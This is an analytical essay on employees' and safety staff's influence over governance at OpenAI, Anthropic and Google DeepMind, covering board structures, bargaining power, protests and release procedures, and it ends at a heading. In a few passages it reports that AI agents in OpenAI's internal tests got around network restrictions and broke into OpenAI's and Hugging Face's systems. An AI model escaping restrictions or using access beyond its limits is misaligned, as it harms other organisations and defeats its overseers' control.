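# Employee and safety-staff voice in the governance of AI companies

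## Who governs an AI company, and what employee voice means

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. As at other companies, the law leaves the important decisions to owners, directors and executives. The employees who build and test the models have no formal vote on most of what the company does with them. Employee voice means their attempts to change such decisions from within, by anything from a complaint to a manager to a seat on the board. It matters most for safety staff, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's own models. Whether employees can gain a lasting say depends partly on who holds power now.

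### Who decides at the three companies

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed who elects the directors. Both are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' return.

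OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, sits under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all of its directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Delaware's attorney general attached conditions when the company took this form in October 2025. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the main ones are that directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on safety and security questions, and that a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release. It is unclear how much oversight the nonprofit adds. The two boards were nearly identical then, and in 2026 the Foundation appointed the heads of Nubank and the bank BNY to both. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, also says the nonprofit does not have the exclusive right to dismiss the company's directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, is the only director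 who works at OpenAI.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Under the structure in the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three. The trust has less control over one of its four seats, because the seventh director needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders will probably control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust Amid Profitability*. The trustees also do not run the company from day to day. The board supervises the executives, and executives and staff decide how to build and deploy the models, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's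 IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Employees other than the co-founders receive a special class of share that carries a vote on "certain limited matters", but they elect no directors, because the trust and the founders can together elect the whole board.

Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, which belongs to Alphabet. It has no foundation or trust above it, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to the parent company's management. Alphabet's shareholders elect its board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. A researcher in London who objects to a release is therefore several steps away from anyone who can make the final decision.

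### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the subject its basic vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He had wondered why the Nigerian railways kept performing badly when competition from lorries for freight should have forced them to improve. He argued that exit had weakened voice because the customers most likely to complain were the first to switch to lorries, and that the railway could do without them because public money covered its losses.

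The same thing can happen to employees who criticize their company. But Hirschman also saw that the possibility of exit gives voice much of its force, since a manager listens harder to someone who might leave. In his scheme, loyalty keeps people in the organization long enough to try voice.

Anthropic had an example of each in September 2026. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's stress-testing of its alignment work (the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend), stayed. He put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at above ten per cent, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon gave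 up whatever influence he had inside the company, while Hubinger kept his, though he too was speaking to the public and not only to his managers. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress the gap between the power to warn, which both men used, and the authority to stop.

Departing employees can also start a rival, as the people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic did. A venture capitalist writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* counts this as influence because the new company puts pressure on the old one. That pressure is real, but a company founded out of concern for safety also adds a competitor to the AI race.

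### Four degrees of voice

Suppose a company has finished a model and wants to release it in three weeks. Its testers have found that the model sometimes acts outside the limits its users set. Management thinks its patch is good enough, but several testers disagree. Those testers' options depend on how much voice they have.

With a right to *information*, employees or their representatives learn what management knows and plans, such as the test results, the patch and the launch date. They may object, but nobody has to answer. The right is still useful because employees can't argue about results they haven't seen, but it is of little use if the results arrive on the morning of the launch.

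*Consultation* adds a duty on management to hear employees before it decides. The testers would put their case to the executives while the release date could still change, but the executives could release the model anyway. European works councils, which all the employees of a workplace elect, have consultation rights on certain matters. The danger is that the hearing changes nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record, made before the decision, of who objected, what they said, and whether the person in charge accepted, overrode or ignored it. A public summary would name anyone who overrode a warning, while the objectors' names would stay with an outside supervisor. The researchers also describe how a company could undermine the scheme by logging objections after the decision, so that the record shows only that somebody listened.

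*Consent* means that the release cannot go ahead until the employees or their representatives agree. This is called co-management, or usually codetermination where the law requires it through works councils or employee seats on the board. The testers could hold the model back until management fixed the fault or persuaded them that the patch was enough. They could not order the company to build a different model, because a veto can only block a decision.

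The sociologist Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes a second chamber, representing all employees, beside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose top management together, and either could veto the firm's main strategic decisions. Someone would have to decide whether a model release counts as such a decision, and a company that releases a model every few weeks would have good reason to call most releases routine.

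Employees' power of consent is also easy to overstate. In large German companies, employee representatives hold half the seats on the supervisory board but can't block a decision on their own. Ferreras points out that the shareholders' side picks the chair, who has the casting vote. If the release came to a vote, the shareholders' side could approve it by voting together, even if every employee representative objected.

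*Control* is at the far end, where employees make the decision themselves or choose the people who make it. In a worker cooperative the members elect the board, so the executives deciding on the release would owe their jobs to the staff. Ferreras notes that this legal form already exists, but she considers full conversion too large an overhaul and prefers the second chamber. Funding is another obstacle, because the Brookings essay puts the cost of training a single model at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and whoever gave a cooperative that much money would probably ask for a say in return.

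### Voice over what, and for whom

The same workforce can have different degrees of voice on different questions. Its consent might be required for changes to shift patterns, while it isn't even informed about releases. So it matters whether a right covers working conditions (pay, hours, dismissals, safety at work) or extends to what the company builds and for whom. Most labour institutions developed to deal with working conditions, but AI employees have often cared about the product. The Brookings essay mentions staff who pushed back against military contracts and staff who asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their own employer. The two kinds of question can overlap. A launch date that gives testers four days to do two weeks' work affects their workload and can also cause them to miss faults in the product.

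Which employees get a voice matters just as much. Safety staff are a small part of the workforce, and their interests can differ from their colleagues'. A delay that looks prudent to a tester may waste a year of an engineer's work, lose a salesman his customer, and cost all of them money. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An employee whose savings are in shares she cannot sell until May has a reason to dislike bad news before then. Safety staff who own shares have the same incentive, but their job is to raise problems.

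Employee power can work against safety oversight, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board dismissed Altman, employees threatened to leave en masse, and he came back. The Brookings essay rightly cites this as evidence of what staff can do. But the employees used their power against the board, whose job was to hold the executives to the company's mission. They may have been right to, since the board explained itself poorly. Even so, the case gives reason to doubt that employee voice will necessarily lead to more caution.

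It also leaves a problem for anyone designing a right of consent. If all employees vote, the others can outvote the safety staff. Limiting the vote to safety staff gives a great deal of power to a small group, and management can change that group's opinions by changing whom it hires. The Brookings essay describes an urge at some laboratories to recruit only "true believers".

### The case for employee voice, and the main worry

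The argument for giving employees a say rests mostly on what they know. Ferreras holds that AI changes too fast for outsiders to regulate well, and that insiders know much more about it, much sooner. In her view, the people making a model keep deciding what it is for as they build it, so they have to make ethical judgments during that work rather than leave them to an inspection afterwards. The Brookings essay argues that the people closest to the technology know which fixes would help and which would backfire, and that they can act faster than a legislature.

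The argument depends on employees both seeing dangers first and understanding them, and they can do the first without the second. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A right to stop the tests would have made no difference in those two months unless someone had known there was a reason to use it.

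The main worry about legitimacy is that nobody outside the company elected its employees to govern it. Ferreras compares a firm governed by its shareholders alone to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the voters who choose the Commons live under the laws it passes, whereas almost everyone affected by a powerful model works elsewhere and would be represented by neither the shareholders nor the employees. One can reply that the public did not elect the founders, trustees or shareholders either, and that employees at least know the product. That is a fair answer to someone who would leave every decision to the owners, but not to someone who thinks an elected government should decide. Ferreras hopes that more democratic firms would cooperate better with governments, which is possible, but she gives no evidence for it. Other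 industries have had employee voice for decades, and their experience is a better guide than the analogy to both the value of employees' knowledge and the legitimacy of their role.

### What makes an arrangement durable

Employees' say in governance is worth little if it disappears when someone needs it. From here on, "durable" describes an arrangement that survives a change of leadership, a decision that costs the company money, and employees becoming easier to replace.

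Unlike a leader's promises, a company's rules still apply after a change of leadership. On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may well mean it, but his words do not bind his successor. The founders set more precise terms for their own votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that their controlling share lapses only once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days. An employee right would need equally exact terms to outlast a change of leadership.

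*A costly decision* shows whether the right works when management strongly wants the opposite. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, made a similar point to reporters about Anthropic's public purpose, saying the real test comes when it is expensive. Anthropic cannot easily withhold a finished model, because it has very large bills to pay. The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

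*The loss of scarcity* matters because AI employees get much of their current influence from being hard to replace. The Brookings essay quotes a technologist's guess, from early 2025 or before, that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. If many more people learn to do it, or if AI systems take over the work, threatening to resign will no longer give employees influence, and they will keep only what they have in writing and can enforce. All three tests apply to every arrangement in the sections that follow.

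## Bargaining power from scarce skills, and how long it may last

AI researchers owe their influence to their scarcity, and they are scarce partly because a doctorate in the right field takes years. Brookings puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. Law professor Kate Andrias says in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that engineers who build generative AI are expensive to train and hire.

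High pay is good evidence that losing these people would hurt a company, but weaker evidence that the company will let them decide which customers it serves, because raising salaries may cost less than turning a customer away.

### When a company gives way

Suppose a company wants to sign a contract that many of its researchers oppose. Giving way would cost it the profit on the contract, *C*. If it signs, there is a chance *p* that a group of researchers will leave, and their departure would cause a loss *L*, mostly because the next model would come out late. If the company has promised never to sign such contracts, breaking its word also brings a penalty *F*, such as damages, a fine or lost customers. A company that cares only about money will give way when

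*pL* + *F* > *C*

The table follows one company as AI takes over more of its research. All figures are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| State of research | Chance of departures (*p*) | Loss if they leave (*L*) | Expected loss (*pL*) | Penalty (*F*) | Cost of conceding (*C*) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers scarce | 30% | 500 | 150 | 0 | 100 | Concedes |
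| Partly automated | 30% | 200 | 60 | 0 | 100 | Withdraws the concession |
| Partly automated | 30% | 200 | 60 | 50 | 100 | Keeps its word |
| Mostly automated | 30% | 100 | 30 | 50 | 100 | Withdraws the concession |
| Mostly automated | 30% | 100 | 30 | 120 | 100 | Keeps its word |

At first the company gives up $100 million by refusing the contract, to avoid an expected loss of $150 million. Its executives may sincerely call this a matter of principle. Once automation means the company would lose only $200 million if staff carried out their threat, the expected loss falls to $60 million, and the company signs the contract.

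A $50 million penalty delays the point at which the company changes its mind, because the loss from departures must then fall below about $167 million rather than about $333 million. To protect the concession however easy the researchers become to replace, the penalty must exceed the concession's whole cost. The company will also discount the penalty by the chance that it won't have to pay. If employees have an even chance of winning in court, $120 million in damages counts as $60 million in the company's decision.

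The model overstates the employees' bargaining power because it holds *p* steady. Rivals that automate their own research will have fewer jobs to offer, so the chance of departures should fall along with the loss. The company can also pay people to stay. Suppose that, in the first row, $40 million in bonuses would cut the chance of departures from 30% to 5%. The bonuses and the remaining expected loss of $25 million total $65 million, which is less than the contract is worth, so the company pays the bonuses and signs.

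Google seems to have used pay to keep DeepMind's founders in 2017. They had grown worried about what Google would do with their inventions and tried to break away. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

The number of employees willing to leave also matters, since one departure rarely does much damage. Brookings concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, and that others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign. A threat to resign works when the company believes that many will leave together, but each employee would prefer that colleagues took the risk. A public letter is an easy way to find out how many people object, but because signing is easy, it is weak evidence that any of them will leave.

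### Project Maven

The best-known victory came in 2018, over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access* reports that thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it and that several resigned. Andrias writes that employees also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. Google did not renew the contract in 2019. It also published AI principles in which it pledged to avoid weapons and surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms.

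Google removed that pledge in February 2025, so this part of the win lasted between six and seven years, a fairly long time for a promise that employees could not enforce. The effect on the Pentagon was smaller because Palantir took over the contract.

Google dropped the pledge while its researchers were still scarce. Google DeepMind's Hassabis defended the change by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI. In the model's terms, the cost of the concession had risen. If the contract in the first row of the table were worth $200 million, the company would sign it even though its employees were no easier to replace. So employees can lose a concession well before automation weakens their bargaining power.

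### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

OpenAI's staff made a far stronger threat in November 2023. After the nonprofit board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. The threat was believable because Microsoft had jobs ready for them, and their departure would have left the board governing an almost empty company. Altman was back within five days. Three years later he still runs OpenAI, which makes this the employees' most lasting win.

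But it reversed a decision of the board that was supposed to oversee Altman, and the employees did not get a seat or a vote of their own. They also had powerful allies, since Altman and Microsoft wanted the same result. The episode is therefore poor evidence that the same employees could beat their chief executive and largest backer in a dispute over safety.

Brookings asks readers to imagine how the dismissal might have gone with an elected employee on the board. The directors would at least have had a better idea before the vote of how the staff would react. They might still have dismissed him, but they would probably have prepared an explanation.

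### Nimbus and the Pentagon contracts

Google's response to protest hardened in 2024. Protesting employees wanted the company to end Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government in 2021. Google fired 50 of them, Lovely reports, and kept the contract. A company fires people it thinks it can do without, and the firings also warn other staff that protesting may get them fired too. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, found some signs that staff at large AI companies had become less inclined to resist military work. The dismissals may be one reason, though Reis does not test that.

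Resistance revived in February 2026, after the Pentagon turned against Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to keep the same two limits. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatories on 27 February, and 김 (2026), in *우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발*, reported 957 by 4 March. According to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*, the organisers checked that each signatory had a Google or OpenAI email address.

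The signatories understood their bargaining problem well. They argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this could work only while neither knew the other's position. If every company refuses, the buyer has no other supplier, and each company loses less by refusing. The letter made many employees' position known, but it could not bind their chief executives.

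OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work within days. After criticism that the military might use its models on civilians, it added a ban on domestic surveillance, 김 reports. This is a partial win, though the public outcry may have contributed as much as the staff did. How long the ban held is unclear. Clubic reports doubts about whether the limits would survive changes in the law, and Lovely reports that by May, OpenAI was among the companies whose agreements allowed the Pentagon "any lawful use".

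A separate campaign at Google failed. On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could neither see nor stop the military's use of its models on a classified network, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, and NewsGhana reports that about two-fifths worked at Google DeepMind. By 1 May the Pentagon had named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

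The campaign failed despite having access to senior people. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes spending months trying to stop the deal from inside. He made his case over lunch to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had publicly opposed mass surveillance and signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Senior managers assured Turner that Google would not give in. He also proposed his own framework, which he says nobody evaluated.

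Since Maven, Google had spent years rebuilding its defence business, and the government had just shown with Anthropic that it would punish a company for refusing, so Google might lose much more than one contract by saying no. The 600 people were also well under one per cent of Google's workforce, whereas nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed the 2023 letter there.

Some staff did resign, but a few at a time and after Google had signed. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director left in June. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) relays a BBC report that several more people have left or are leaving Google DeepMind.

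Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, was one of those who left in October. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she had stopped work the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. She had joined to work on AI that routes power through the electrical grid more efficiently. Losing her may have set that work back, but it probably had very little effect on the military contract.

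### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than any of these. His post on X had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of data, but only the last four months were at Anthropic. He left before any of his shares vested, so nobody could accuse him of talking up their value.

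He complained more about the race between companies than about anything he had seen Anthropic do. According to Mint, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared what it would do as the pressure grew. He wanted the American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as adding that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

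People inside the companies reacted quickly. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google met in encrypted chats and at private dinners to organise, and some urged their executives to pause, according to a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times and based on accounts from a dozen employees. Within the week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

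Coxon probably helped bring this about, but he wasn't the only cause. Many of the same researchers had been alarmed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. Altman's offer was also easy to make, since it didn't oblige him to do anything until his competitors moved. The employees gained no right they could enforce if he changed his mind.

In the bargaining model, a resignation of this kind is a weak move, because the company can no longer avoid the loss by conceding. The resignation can then add pressure only by making managers think others are more likely to follow. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, seems to have had this weakness in mind when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She urged those still in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

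### Turning temporary power into something lasting

If the bargaining power of AI employees is going to fade, they have reason to use it to get something more binding than a promise. The best-known argument for this comes from the history of voting. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why the rich of nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people who would then tax them. They concluded that the rich did so because they faced a threat of revolution and because that threat came and went.

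In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can revolt in some years but not in others. When they can, the elite can buy peace with higher taxes on itself and payments to the poor. But once the danger has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying. The poor know this, so a promise of future payments is worth little to them, even if the elite is sincere when it makes the promise. Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because the poor majority can then set taxes itself every year, including those when it could not revolt.

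Let *T* be the yearly payment, *q* the chance that any given year is dangerous, and β the weight that people put on next year compared with this one. In a dangerous year, the vote is worth *T*/(1 − β) to a poor person, and a promise that the elite keeps only in dangerous years is worth *T*(1 − β(1 − *q*))/(1 − β). With invented values of 1 for *T* and 0.9 for β, the vote is worth 10. The promise is worth 9.1 if nine years in ten are dangerous and 1.9 if one year in ten is. If the danger will never return, the promise is worth 1, which is only this year's payment. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later posted a correction to the paper, but this calculation follows directly from the assumption that payments stop in quiet years.

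This implies that a group with permanent power needs institutions less and is less likely to get them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state under its old rulers, while Britain and France extended the vote. Their main evidence is that reform tended to follow unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1831 reform bill, said openly that he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

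The argument implies that while AI employees' skills are scarce, their employers will treat them well and listen to them, so an elected council or a binding contract will seem unnecessary. By the time employees see the need for one, they may no longer have the bargaining power to get it.

DeepMind's founders came close to following this advice. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook for twice as much. In return for the lower price, Lovely writes, Google agreed to bar military use of DeepMind's technology and to put any future artificial general intelligence under an independent ethics board. The board met once, in 2015, and the bar on military use lasted about ten years. The founders had asked for institutions when their bargaining position was strongest, but the terms still failed. One likely reason is that the people with the best claim to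 enforce them worked for Google after the sale.

The comparison with voting also fails in two respects. The elite loses everything in a revolution, so almost any concession is better. A wave of resignations would delay a company by some months and cost it a good deal of money, but it may prefer that to making concessions. Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that getting people to act together isn't a problem, because revolutionaries can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who didn't take part. Employees can't exclude their colleagues in this way, so if a few researchers risk their careers and win a limit on military work, everyone else at the company benefits too.

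Their assumption that the elite cannot take the vote back matters even more. They defend it by saying that excluding people becomes difficult once parties have formed. But their own history includes an exception: France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849 and took the vote away from 2.8 million men the following year. A board could abolish a staff council it had created by resolution more easily than that. A token seat would not help much either. In the model, a reform that leaves the poor short of a majority doesn't make promises more believable, because the elite can still outvote them. For employees, the equivalent of a majority would be a veto, or a right that a court or regulator enforces.

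Founders might share power because they believe in it. Acemoglu and Robinson reject this kind of explanation for why the poor got the vote, because Enlightenment ideas had circulated for decades before most poor men could vote. They accept it for women's suffrage in Britain, which they thought had little effect on how much the rich paid. The same pattern is likely in companies. Well-meaning executives will readily give employees a say when they have little to lose by it, but employees can infer almost nothing from that about what will happen when the executives have a lot to lose.

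### How fast AI is taking over the work

All of this assumes that the scarcity will end. Lovely argues that AI researchers' power is near its peak because they are building systems that can do their job, and that they will lose their leverage before other workers do. The Brookings essay, written in early 2025, predicted instead that AI employees' power would grow as the technology became more powerful. Which prediction is right depends largely on how much of AI research AI can do.

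The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure calls for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look advanced. Humans also still supervise the work that counts as led by Claude.

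The figure for code is higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with low single digits before February 2025. This is also the company's own count. Writing most of the code is far from doing most of the work, because somebody has to decide what to build and whether it is any good. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

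OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. A company that relies on such a system still needs people who can tell when it has gone wrong.

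*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) also reports a small independent test, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering on their own, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, and newer models have come out since, but the result fits the companies' own descriptions of models that have become good at carrying out research and are less reliable at judging its value.

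Partial automation could increase the remaining researchers' bargaining power for a while. If ten people directing AI agents come to do what fifty people did before, the company loses five times as much work when one of them leaves. In the model, *L* would rise before it fell. Both predictions may therefore come true, Brookings's over the next year or two and Lovely's after that.

But the forty who are no longer needed would have no leverage, and the ten who remain would be easier to satisfy. A company can afford very large bonuses for ten people and can choose them partly for their loyalty. An open letter with ten signatures also looks less impressive than one with a thousand. Researchers who want a lasting right for the whole workforce therefore need to act while many of them are still hard to replace.

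Nobody knows how long employees will keep this bargaining power. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it could easily miss that date. Negotiating too late is worse for employees than negotiating too early. If they seek binding terms two years before they need to, they may use up effort and goodwill on protection they could have obtained later, but if they start two years too late, their employer has little reason to negotiate. An employer that expects its researchers to become replaceable also has a strong incentive to prolong the talks until they are.

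## What authority safety staff hold inside the company

Some safety staff have a formal role in release decisions, so they can influence those decisions without threatening to resign. How much influence they have depends on whether they can block a release or only advise on it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who run the tests can only advise.

### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI sets out its procedure in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on models that could cause severe harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The policy requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability.

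At OpenAI, technical staff measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. A head of preparedness leads this work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

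Testers can cause some delay by asking for another round of tests, but executives decide whether to wait. Executives also employ the testers and the members of the advisory group, and in the United States an employer can usually fire people without giving a reason.

These steps come late in a model's development. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, when there was no release to approve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. The reviewers "may" take their conclusions to the advisory group, but that wording leaves it unclear who decides when they do.

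Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI had said it would review the framework at least once a year and update it before any model reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach that level while the April 2025 text was still in force. The company had already begun a rewrite, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

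OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May to meet new duties in California and the European Union, though it still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach. The new framework has more legal force because breaking it can bring penalties under California law. But according to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The law therefore does little to protect the safety leaders' role in those decisions.

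### The Safety and Security Committee

Only one body at OpenAI, a committee of directors, has a clear power to block model releases. The board set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when the nonprofit's board gave the committee its present powers and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

A year later, the committee's powers became a condition of OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the company's promises that the committee will stay with the nonprofit and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. A memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) adds a contract between the nonprofit and the company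 that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The committee could already halt releases, so the undertakings mainly make that power harder to remove. Before them, the nonprofit's board could have withdrawn it. Now California has to agree in writing before the memorandum can end, and either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. These terms stay in place if the chief executive changes. The protection is weaker against changes to the committee's authority, because OpenAI only has to give California advance notice of material ones. If the board narrowed that authority, the attorney general would have to object, and perhaps go to court, to stop the change.

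The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up models on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and the committee meets that standard. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models it delayed, for how long, and how much money the delays cost.

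The committee may be unable to keep up with the company. Its members are part-time directors, and all but Kolter also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI has not explained what counts as a safety and security decision, or whether the committee knew about the earlier failures that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Critics had raised similar doubts when the deal was new, and Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes the nonprofit as "nominally in control".

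The undertakings give safety staff little power of their own. Staff get no seat on the committee, no right to put a case to it, and no right to sue if OpenAI breaches the undertakings. Only the attorneys general can act on a breach. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, which do not depend on the committee's powers. No court has yet ruled on them.

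### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer more than an advisory role. Under the version in force in 2025, safety teams tested the model and wrote up the results, colleagues and outside experts commented, and the officer and the chief executive then decided together whether to proceed. They had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before proceeding, but did not need the consent of either. The 2026 rewrite appears to leave the same two people in charge.

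The officer's duties included approving training and release decisions, so in principle he could delay a model by refusing approval. The policy set out no public procedure for resolving a disagreement between him and the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer. Those roles make him harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but they also mean he helped direct the research behind the releases he approved.

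When Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it also published a critical review by its own stress-testing team, which Hubinger leads. Testers elsewhere rarely have this advantage. The reviewers could not block anything, but their public disagreement made it hard for executives to claim that nobody had raised a problem.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
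|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Technical staff under the head of preparedness | Safety teams |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal reviewers and some outside experts |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can delay or overrule a release | Safety and Security Committee | The board |
| Who appoints and dismisses the testers | The executives | The executives |
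| Who appoints and dismisses the chief executive | The company's board, which the nonprofit appoints | The board, on which the trust elects four of seven directors |

### How companies have taken authority back

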